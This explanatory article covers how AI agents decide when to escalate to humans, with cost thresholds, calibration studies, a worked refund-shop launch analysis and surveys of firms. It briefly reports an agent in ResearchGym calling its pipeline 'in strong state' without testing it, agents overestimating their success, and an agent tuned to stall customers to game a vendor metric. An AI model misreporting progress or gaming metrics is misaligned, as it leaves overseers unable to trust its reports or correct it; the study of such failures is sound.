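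Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and made a prediction with a one-sentence reason. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a human. The first prompt usually included a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Because the hint gave the reliability of a prediction, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could measure how readily a model escalates at a given accuracy, separately from the model's confidence in its predictions.

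Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but some escalated far more than others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the cases, which they call its *implicit threshold*. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio at which that threshold would be right.

| Family | Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
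|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| | Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the model would escalate most cases even if the hint indicated 100% certainty. The figures are approximate because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily, so a straight line fits them poorly. But the gaps between models are still large, and neither a model's size nor its family predicts its threshold.

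These prompts stated no costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a business that adopts a model also adopts its threshold. If the refund agent's probabilities were accurate, a threshold of 53% would put the shop at setting B, and one of 91% would put it at setting C. A threshold over 100% would put it close to setting E, which costs four times as much as C.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases both without a hint and with a hint of 85%, they put its self-estimate at 85%. The self-estimate was higher than the actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averaged by model, self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, and actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

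Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident more often than not. GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average: it estimated its accuracy at 80%, and its actual accuracy was 78%. But its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. Correcting the model's confidence using loan data would make its decisions on comments worse, so operators have to measure calibration on the task the agent will do.

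### Stating the costs in the prompt

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation. The best threshold is then 75%. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the accuracy given in the hint was below 75% and acted when it was above.

| Set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
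| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the error costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it was also allowed extra reasoning. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gains from combining stated costs with extra reasoning are large.

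Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film task, which they had left out of training.

That result depends on the hint. Without it, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%, because the model did the same calculation with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates the model's judgment, since the average includes cost ratios such as 50, where almost any plausible accuracy leads to escalation. At a ratio of 4, where the decision depends on the exact accuracy, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic of the cost rule in training,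 but not how to estimate its own accuracy.

If a shop's records show that its refund agent gets 97% of damaged-item claims right but only 88% of late-return claims, the shop can supply the missing figures by putting those rates in the prompt. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models, and the differences within each model family give no basis for guessing the newer models' thresholds.

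### Confidence targets

The same idea has influenced the design of tests for language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that tests should state a *confidence target* in their instructions. A model should answer only if its chance of being right is above the target *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The paper does not try to match the penalty to real harm, because the harm depends on the application and its users. An operator that has estimated the cost of its own errors can set the penalty to match, and the refund shop's threshold of 0.933 gives a penalty of 14.

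Current models are poor at following stated targets for when to answer and when to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models such targets in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. The models declined more questions as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that declined every question.

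Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points for ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models almost never declined to answer, even at the highest penalties, and telling them to use their own confidence when deciding made no real difference. Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' choices with the cost rule, applied to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score at high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, because the rule did not correct their overconfidence.

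GPT-5-mini did respond to costs in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, most likely because their prompt supplied the accuracy and asked for the decision in a separate turn.

A model can also become more cautious without taking costs into account. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models on 1,000 short factual questions. With a stated target of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the share declined by less than one percentage point. Rewording the rule without changing the target moved the share between 10% and 35%.

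An operator can run the same check by giving an agent the same cases with different stated costs. If the agent escalates just as often when an error costs $2,000 as when it costs $15, its escalation rate depends on the wording of the instructions. The models Moon tested were small, and larger ones may do better.

Training a model to follow stated targets has had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method developed after an earlier one failed to make behaviour vary with the target. Moon trained a model on targets of 50% and 90%, but it answered fewer questions at an easier target of 30% than at 50%. At a target of 75% it answered 1% of the questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%. An escalation policy that relies only on a model's training or instructions could fail in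 the same way after a seemingly harmless edit to the prompt.

### A second model that predicts errors

The alternative is to decide outside the model when to escalate. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*, where a language model labels posts and videos that may break a platform's rules. The model answers with a single number that stands for yes, no, "not enough evidence" or "the policy does not cover this". Because the answer is one number, the software can read the probability the model gave to each option. A much simpler model (a ridge regression) uses those probabilities, the confidence the language model states in words and the two "inconclusive" flags to estimate the chance that the label is right. If that chance is below a threshold, the case goes to a human.

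On 1,680 texts with labels for hate, violence and similar categories, the second model separated right from wrong labels better than the probabilities alone. For GPT-4o-mini, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.84 to 0.93. Although the stated confidence was poorly calibrated, removing it raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%. Asking the model to reason before answering made its confidence less accurate, so Bachar and colleagues left that step out. The gains were less consistent on 1,500 videos, where the second model ranked errors worse than the raw probabilities did for some models.

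Bachar and colleagues calculated the cost of a review by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly wage, and estimated what an undetected error costs in lost customers. A review cost 0.64 times as much as an error, so an error cost only about 1.6 times as much as a review. On the text data, they report that trusting every GPT-4o-mini label cost $127, and that using the second model cut this to $38.

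The $38 cannot be the full cost. If 150 errors cost $127, each error costs about $0.85 and each review about $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone cost about $80. The published formula leaves caught errors out of the losses and also subtracts their cost from the total, so it counts the saving from each one twice. The table shows the cost recalculated as reviews plus missed errors, using numbers of caught errors inferred from the published costs.

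| Method, for GPT-4o-mini | Reviews | Errors caught, of 150 | Published cost | Reviews plus missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every label | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Threshold on the gap between the top two probabilities | 331 | about 103 | $132 | about $219 |
| Second model | 148 | about 100 | $38 | about $122 |

The second model clearly improves on the simpler score, catching nearly as many errors with less than half the reviews. But it costs only about 4% less than trusting every label. For the other six models on this dataset, the same calculation puts the second model's cost at or slightly above that of trusting every label, and in some cases well above. At a cost ratio of 1.6, a review lowers the total cost only if the label has at least a 64% chance of being wrong, and few predictors can find many such cases.

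The same predictor would be worth far more to a business whose errors are expensive. At the refund shop's prices of $60 and $4, trusting every label would cost $9,000, and reviewing the 148 cases would reduce that to about $3,600. Unlike a probability, the flags also help decide who should handle a case. One flagged for missing evidence can go to a senior reviewer, and one flagged as a gap in the policy can go to whoever writes the rules.

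### Choosing the threshold on held-out cases

Bachar and colleagues set their threshold by testing candidates on past cases, as Ling and Sheng suggest doing when probabilities are inaccurate. They tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on a fifth of the training data, kept the one with the lowest cost, and measured the result on cases they had not used. This *threshold sweep* needs separate test cases because the threshold that does best on one sample does so partly by luck.

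Any mistake in the costs carries over to the sweep's results. The usual rule would set the threshold at 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, but the lowest-cost thresholds in the sweep were near 0.5. Crediting caught errors twice pushes the threshold up, which leads to more reviews.

The sample also needs to contain enough errors. The refund shop's choice between B and C depends on the 125 errors in 10,000 requests that C catches and B misses. A sample of 200 past requests would contain 2.5 of these on average, and about 29% of such samples would contain so few that B would look cheaper. With 1,000 requests, B would look cheaper in about 1.5% of samples.

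A team whose stakes vary from case to case cannot rely on a single threshold chosen by a sweep and has to recalibrate. Moon measured how much data this takes with one small model and a target of 75%. With 100 labelled questions, the recalibrated rule scored worse than declining every question. It scored better with 200, and only slightly better again with 2,540.

Recalibration works only if the labelled cases resemble the new ones. Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the resulting rule to another set, which deliberately included obscure subjects. At a target of 75%, the rule answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had declined them all. A refund shop that changes its returns policy or starts selling a new kind of product should therefore expect to need a new threshold, set using newly labelled cases.

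### Confidence in long tasks

An agent that researches a question or repairs software may take dozens of steps, unlike one handling a short refund request, and an operator would like to know early if it is going to fail. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded on 22% of their tasks predicted a success rate of 77%. Calibration was best when the prompt asked the agent to look for bugs in the work instead of assessing it.

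*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research problems, includes a transcript of this overconfidence. An agent trying to improve a machine-learning method wrote, without having run a comparison, that its "pipeline is in strong state". Its average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the existing method. An operator relying on the agent's progress reports to decide when to step in would not have done so.

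Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, measured how well a model's confidence predicts success at different points in a task. Five open models, the largest with a trillion parameters, searched the web to answer difficult questions and reported their confidence at every step. At the end, this confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities did better than 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. At that point the models reported 77% confidence on average, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

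Li and colleagues also report the precision and recall of predicting failure whenever confidence falls below a cutoff. If the agent escalated every task below the cutoff, these would be its escalation precision and recall.

| When | Cutoff | Escalation precision | Escalation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.8 | 68% | 62% |
| Halfway | 0.9 | 64% | 96% |
| At the end | 0.8 | 95% | 46% |
| At the end | 0.9 | 88% | 76% |

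About 62% of all attempts failed, so precision of 64% is little better than escalating at random. Li and colleagues think early confidence is a weak signal because the agents keep changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of attempts included at least one change of approach, and the average was 8.5 changes. An operator learns little from an agent's low confidence in an approach if the agent is about to drop it.

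Coding agents gave better early warning. On a set of command-line tasks, three of the models scored between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through. They also changed direction less often, perhaps because commands that alter files are harder to abandon than a web search.

Training can make an agent's early confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent at every step for confidence that matched the final result of the task. In a simulated household, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, mostly because it learned to recognise hard tasks at the first step. It was still poor at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising hard tasks is more useful for escalation, because the agent can send them to a person before starting work on them.

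Some of the apparent skill in such studies comes from the length of the attempt. In an experiment on recorded attempts, Hathidara found that the step number and output length predicted success about as well as the trained confidence, or better, in two of three environments. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) deliberately uses this kind of information by training a separate, simple model on features of the whole run, such as how uncertain the early steps were and how confidence changed.

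### Handing over partway through

Shaikh's agent can hand a task over at any point, so it faces a *stopping problem*, a repeated choice between stopping now and taking another step at some cost. Choosing whether to ask a customer for a photograph before deciding on a refund is the same problem with one step left.

The solution works backward from the last step. There, the agent compares the cost of handing over with the expected cost of its own answer, which gives the usual threshold. One step earlier, it compares the cost of handing over with the cost of another step plus the average cost of choosing well afterwards. Repeating this back to the first step gives a threshold for every step.

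A simpler rule compares handing over now with finishing alone and ignores the chance to decide later. In Shaikh's simulation, tasks had 40 steps and the agent began with a 60% chance of success. The simple rule's threshold started at 0.83, so it handed over 62% of the tasks at the first step. The full solution kept its threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it rose to 0.75. The full solution was 96.0% accurate at a cost of 0.111 per task, while the simple rule was 93.4% accurate at a cost of 0.129.

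Shaikh, an independent researcher, also ran a test with real models in August 2026. A coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand any of 257 programming tasks to a version with 7 billion. As the small model wrote, the software estimated its chance of success from its token probabilities and handed the task over once the estimate fell below a fixed threshold. This reached 75% accuracy with 30% less computing than letting the small model finish every task before any handover, because it cut off answers that were going to fail. With a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through.

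We can learn little from this result about handing over to people. The test used one pair of small models, one run and a fixed threshold, so it did not try the step-by-step solution. The saving was in computing time, which costs very little compared with a reviewer's wages. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one got wrong, so no threshold could have raised accuracy above 83%. The estimate was weakest early on, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.51, which rose to 0.76 by the end.

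The best time to check a refund agent's confidence is probably just before it pays or refuses, when it has read the order and the policy but has done nothing the shop would need to reverse. A coding agent may delete files halfway through a task, so it needs a check before each action that is hard to undo, even though its confidence is less informative then than at the end of the task.

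## From an operating point to a launch decision

The cheapest of the refund agent's five settings could still cost more than having no agent. Whoever approves the launch has to compare that setting's cost with the cost of the shop's current process, and then check how much the result depends on figures the shop has only estimated.

### The process the agent would replace

Suppose staff now settle all 10,000 requests. Each request takes them 16 minutes, which costs $8 at $30 an hour, and they get 2% of them wrong. The agent would add $0.50 per request for the model and software, and $6,000 a month for testing, monitoring and maintenance. The table compares one month of the present process with one month of the agent at setting C. The last column assumes a catch rate of 50%, which is probably more realistic than assuming reviewers catch every error.

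| Monthly cost | Staff handle everything | Agent, perfect reviewers | Agent, reviewers who catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $80,000 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| Wrong decisions, at $60 each | $12,000 (200) | $4,500 (75) | $17,250 (about 288) |
| Running costs | none | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Total | $92,000 | $21,000 | $33,750 |

With the weaker reviewers, the agent saves $58,250 a month but makes about 88 more wrong decisions than the staff do now. The $60 covers only the shop's own losses, so the saving alone doesn't show an approver what customers lose from those decisions.

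Not launching is cheaper than the first column suggests if the shop cannot quickly reduce its wage bill. If it keeps paying the whole team and has no other work for them, launching raises the monthly cost from $92,000 to $108,250. The launch pays off only once the shop finds a use for at least 22% of the freed time or stops paying for it. The money already spent on building the agent should not affect the decision, because it is gone either way.

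Including running costs, an agent that never asks for help would cost $41,000 a month, and one that escalated everything to the weaker reviewers would cost $66,000. Both are cheaper than the present process, which costs $92,000, so a saving over that process doesn't show that a setting is good.

### Approving one segment at a time

The average of $60 per wrongful action can combine very different errors. Suppose 10 of the agent's 500 would-be errors are account takeovers, in which a thief has got into a customer's account and asks for the money. Each takeover costs the shop $2,000, while the other 490 errors cost about $20 each. All 10 takeovers occur among 100 requests that involve account security, such as a refund to a payment card added that week. With perfect reviewers, the monthly costs are as follows.

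| | 100 account-security requests | 9,900 other requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting C for every request | $3,070 | $6,930 | $10,000 |
| Humans take all account-security requests, setting B for the rest | $400 | $5,930 | about $6,300 |

Setting C escalates too few account-security requests and too many ordinary refunds. A mistake on an account-security request costs $2,000, so the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong is above 0.2%, which in practice means always. A mistake on an ordinary refund costs $20, which makes B the cheapest setting for those requests. The approver can therefore approve the agent for ordinary refunds and refuse it for account security. Ordinary refunds make up 99% of the volume but only a third of what the shop would lose if the agent acted on every request.

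If reviewers catch half of the wrong proposals, the split saves less, with a cost of about $19,300 compared with $22,750. More than half of the remaining cost comes from the five takeovers that the reviewers would approve. Those requests need a better check as well as human review. If phoning the customer on a number already on file cost $40 and stopped 95% of takeovers, the cost of the segment would fall from $10,400 to $5,000.

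A segment is useful only if the software can recognise it before the agent acts and the test contains enough cases of it. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about 10 account-security requests and a single takeover, so staff would have to deliberately collect more of these cases. Segments also share the same reviewers, so time spent on one is unavailable to the others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* addresses this by minimising the expected loss across all cases, with a separate cap on errors in each group and a shared limit on reviewer hours.

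### Which assumption would reverse the decision

A *sensitivity check* varies the assumptions to see when the decision changes. The table changes one figure at a time, starting from one average error cost, a catch rate of 50% and the costs above. After each change, the shop can switch to whichever of the five settings is cheapest.

| Assumption | Value used | Launching stops paying | C stops being the best setting |
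|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a wrongful action | $60 | above about $900 | below $57 or above about $350 |
| Base rate | 5% | above about 20% | below 4.7% or above about 26% |
| Catch rate | 50% | never | below 47% |
| Requests per month | 10,000 | below about 930 | above about 10,900, when reviewers run out of time |
| Staff time per request without the agent | 16 minutes | below about 4 minutes | never |

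Small changes in three of the five assumptions could reverse the choice between B and C, but B would cost only $210 a month more than C, so better estimates would not be worth much. The launch decision is less sensitive to the assumptions. It is most sensitive to staff time, since the agent saves nothing if staff can settle a typical request in four minutes. A shop can measure staff time in a few days, and should do so before paying for a more precise estimate of the agent's error rate.

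Changing one figure at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. Suppose a wrongful action costs $120, the base rate is 10%, reviewers catch 30% of errors and volume is 5,000 requests. No single one of these changes would reverse the decision to launch, but together they make the agent more expensive than the staff, at $56,700 a month compared with $52,000.

Most of this checking needs no new test, because the same results can be scored again under different error costs. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) does this for robots that can act or defer, varying the cost of an error from 0.5 to 20 times the cost of a deferral. As that ratio rises, the best policy moves from accepting every prediction to deferring heavily.

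When nobody can estimate the harm an error does, a team can replay past work with a few deliberate errors and observe the effects. Beaumaster and Schrater used this method to predict how accurate a system must be to be worth using. In their task-assignment experiments, the prediction was always within 3 percentage points of the value from a full set of trials.

The table also assumes that an error does the same harm however many actions go unreviewed. That is reasonable for refunds, but a coding agent builds later changes on earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a model in which the harm from each unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that go unreviewed. In one example, the harm starts at about a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review roughly a fifth of the actions. If the harm stayed at that starting level, the best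 policy would be to review none.

### What an approver should see

The most complete published procedure for qualifying an agent comes from Scale AI, which sells AI data and evaluation services. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on 750 clinical-audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence. The researchers used half of the cases to choose the confidence threshold that met a target accuracy with the least human review, then tested that threshold unchanged on the other half.

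A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound for the agent and reviewers together was at least 76%. Nobody reviewed the cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time. They also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify.

| System | Accuracy alone | Share of cases reviewed | Accuracy with review (lower bound) | Reviewer accuracy needed |
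|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% (82.6%) | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% (79.7%) | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% (72.5%) | none is enough |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% (90.0%) | 76% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 would tie on a leaderboard, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human work and better reviewers. GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy of the 16 systems but was the only one that failed to qualify. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds on the first half of the cases, aiming 5 points above the target to allow for luck. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the frozen policies qualified with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

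For the refund agent, an approver could reasonably ask for the following in place of an accuracy figure:

- the number of cases in each of the four outcomes at the proposed setting, and the size, date and source of the test
- the monthly cost of each setting and of the present process, including running costs
- the number of wrong decisions left after review, next to the number that staff make now
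- the same figures for each segment, and a list of the segments the agent may not handle
- the reviewers' catch rate, how often they reject correct proposals, the hours they need, and how many cases they leave unresolved
- the largest loss that one action could cause, and the software limit that prevents a larger one
- the assumptions that would reverse the decision, with the value at which each one does
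- the changes that would end the approval.

The approver should also ask how the test was graded. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that rule-based checks underestimate agents' success on live websites, while language models used as judges overestimate it.

The size of the test limits what error rate anyone can promise. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives the minimum number of graded cases needed to automate some work while keeping errors below a cap, in the difficult case where nothing distinguishes the agent's errors from its correct answers. Suppose the cap is 2%, the true error rate is 1%, and the shop accepts a 5% risk of wrongly approving the agent and a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting it. The minimum is then about 850 cases. If the true rate is 1.5%, the minimum rises to about 3,800.

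### Averages and rare disasters

The main objection to deciding by expected cost is that it doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from a rare disaster with the same average. At setting C with perfect reviewers, the refund agent makes 75 wrongful actions a month, which cost $4,500. An agent with a 1% chance each month of a single $450,000 mistake has the same expected cost. Over three years, it has about a 30% chance of making that mistake at least once, which could put the shop out of business.

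Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, say that defining risk as probability times consequence is misleading because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance. They define risk as the full list of things that could go wrong, each with its probability and damage. They add an entry for scenarios nobody has thought of, so the analyst has to give those a probability too.

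*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* deals with the same problem for AI agents. Its researchers, at Princeton, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on general-assistant tasks and on 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. A language model looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check. It graded the worst violation in each task as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1) in severity. The safety score is

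1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation in every model.

The Princeton study combines its measures of consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. It leaves safety out, arguing that safety violations are a "tail phenomenon" and that averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Instead, it treats any fall in the safety measures as a violation of a hard constraint.

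This is a good reason, but it also applies to the safety score itself. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with a low-severity violation in 4%. The study takes the formula from Kaplan and Garrick, who warned against summarising risk in this way. The customer-service test is also too small to measure rare disasters. An agent with no severe violation in 130 independent attempts could still commit one in up to 2.3% of cases, or about 230 of the refund shop's requests each month. Repeated runs of the same 26 tasks are not independent, so the test cannot rule out even higher rates.

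#### Caps on the error rate

One alternative is to cap the rate of wrongful actions, similar to the cap on average loss that Franc and colleagues studied. Statisticians call this the *Neyman–Pearson* approach. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) distinguishes it from minimising the overall error rate and from minimising errors weighted by cost. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives medical diagnosis as an example of where the approach helps, because some harms of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify.

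*CASEL* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use tools. The software gives each proposed action a risk score and directly carries out those that score below a threshold. It chooses the threshold that lets through the most actions while keeping average harm under a limit, allowing for the size of the test. This allowance matters a great deal when errors are rare. At setting C, 0.87% of the refund agent's own decisions are wrong, which meets a cap of 1%, but the shop would need to grade about 14,000 of them to show this with 95% confidence. At D, where the rate is 0.32%, about 650 would usually be enough. A shop with a small test would have to choose D, although C also meets the cap.

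A cap on the overall rate does not prevent severe errors, because it counts a $20 error and an account takeover equally. Setting C would meet the 1% cap even if all 10 takeovers were among its 75 wrongful actions. Severe errors need their own cap, but the shop sees too few of them to measure their rate.

#### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Another option is to limit *conditional value at risk*, the average loss across the worst few per cent of outcomes. In the worst 5% of months, the agent that makes 75 ordinary errors loses about $5,600 on average, and the one with the rare $450,000 mistake loses $90,000. Chatrath and colleagues allow such a limit in their procedure but do not use one in the clinical test. The measure separates the two agents clearly, but only because the example supplies the 1% chance of the large mistake. A real shop would have to estimate that chance from a list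 of scenarios like the one Kaplan and Garrick describe.

#### The reply that every cap implies a price

Defenders of expected cost reply that a cap still implies a price, as it did in Franc and colleagues' proof. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) solves problems with caps by converting them into problems with costs. For the refund agent, tightening the cap from 0.87% to 0.32% means moving from C to D, which costs $177 in reviews for each wrongful action prevented. Below 0.32%, preventing each further one costs about $1,240. A manager who demands a rate of 0.1% is paying that price, perhaps unknowingly.

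The reply works for errors that happen often, because their costs average out over thousands of requests. It fails for a loss that would close the shop, because there would be no later months to recover the money. It also requires knowing how likely the loss is. A rule that a person must approve every refund above $500 limits the damage whatever the agent's error rate, and the shop can work out what the rule costs by counting those refunds.

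A cap can also rule out all five settings, whereas choosing the cheapest always selects one. Chatrath and colleagues report a system as not qualified when no setting meets the cap. A sensible approver could therefore use expected cost for ordinary refunds and fixed limits for anything that could ruin the shop or a customer.

### When the measure becomes a target

A team or vendor that has to meet one number will find the easiest way to meet it. If the shop pays a vendor for each request settled without a human, the vendor gains by moving from C to B. Escalations fall from 1,375 to 490 and the share of requests the agent settles rises from 86% to 95%, but wrongful actions rise from 75 to 200. The vendor could also have the agent keep asking questions until some customers give up. Those requests count as neither escalations nor wrongful actions, which is why the approver's list includes unresolved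 cases.

A cap on wrongful actions has the opposite weakness, because an agent that escalates every case always meets it. In Chatrath and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only because all of its cases went to a human. Its reported confidence took only five distinct values, and no threshold short of full review met the target on the first half of the cases. Chatrath and colleagues label the result "not a deployment".

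*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) concludes that a limit on risk also needs a guaranteed rate of action. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) likewise requires both a bounded error rate and a minimum share of automated cases, at a stated level of confidence. The refund shop could require the agent to settle at least 80% of requests and get at most 1% of those wrong. Only C passes. B makes too many errors, and D and E settle too few requests.

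Teams can also tune an agent to its test. Under Chatrath and colleagues' rules, a team may not adjust a failed policy on the cases it failed, and any change needs a new set of cases.

### Resetting the threshold after launch

An approval applies to the costs, cases and software as they were at the time of the test. Chatrath and colleagues give different rules for different kinds of change.

If only the assumptions change, such as the price of a review or the target accuracy, the team can recalculate from the old records. For example, if a review rose from $4 to $5 and reviewers still caught half of the errors, B would become cheaper than C. If the definition of a correct decision changes, the team can regrade the saved runs, provided the records include everything the new definition needs. If the model, the tools or the mix of cases changes, the team has to run the agent again and requalify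 it. This includes a new version of the model from its supplier, even if nobody at the shop changed anything.

A change in the mix of cases is the hardest to notice, because the shop learns the right answer only for requests a human has seen. If it checked a random 2% of the agent's own decisions, it would spend $690 a month and find one or two wrongful actions. If the true number of wrongful actions doubled, it would find about three, and nobody could distinguish that from chance in a single month.

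The escalation rate reacts faster and takes no extra work to monitor. If the base rate doubled to 10% because more requests were difficult, setting C would send reviewers 1,750 cases a month instead of 1,375. But the escalation rate doesn't reveal confident errors, as in Shaikh's simulation, so the random checks are still necessary.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes software that resets the threshold automatically. The agent asks for help as rarely as possible, subject to a cap on *missed support*, the share of cases in which help would have improved the result but the agent acted alone. The best policy is to ask for help when the chance that it would improve the result exceeds a threshold.

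Their algorithm asks for help whenever the estimated chance that help is needed is above the threshold, and at random in a small share of the other cases. If a random request shows that help was needed, the threshold drops and the agent asks more often. If an ordinary request proves useful, the threshold rises slightly. This keeps missed support near the chosen cap without assuming anything about how the cases change. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task, the algorithm asked far less often than the model did when deciding for itself, and missed no more of the cases where help mattered.

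The method treats all requests for help as equally costly and all misses as equally bad, so the refund shop would need to run it separately for each segment. It also can't detect errors that the reviewer misses. An approver who lets the threshold reset automatically should set upper and lower limits for it, since a large enough change amounts to a new launch.

### How firms decide now

Many firms already seem to approve agents by segment, though usually by judging which work is low-risk. In a July 2025 Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or non-core work (Fortune, 2025). Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell automation and cloud services, sponsored the survey.

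*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) gives examples of the same approach. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electrical grid, and engineers make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 agents help prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica notes that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

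Firms seem less willing than before to let tests alone approve a change. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports surveys by the news site VentureBeat. Among respondents at organisations with autonomous agents, the share who said they already let some changes go live on automated test results alone, or were building systems to allow it within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

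The fall is probably real among the people who answered, but its size is uncertain. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents, so the margin of error would be about nine points even for a random sample. The samples were instead separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the August group included more people with the final say on buying AI. Among those buyers, the fall was larger, from 88% to 61%. An earlier wave of the survey, which Machine Learning Times reprinted, put the share at two-thirds. The share varies too much between waves to be a good guide to the whole market.

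The firms have reason to be careful with test results. In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that an agent had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. In a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by the communications company Sinch, 74% said their firms had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after launch, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. The rate was 81% among firms with the most mature oversight, perhaps because they notice more failures.

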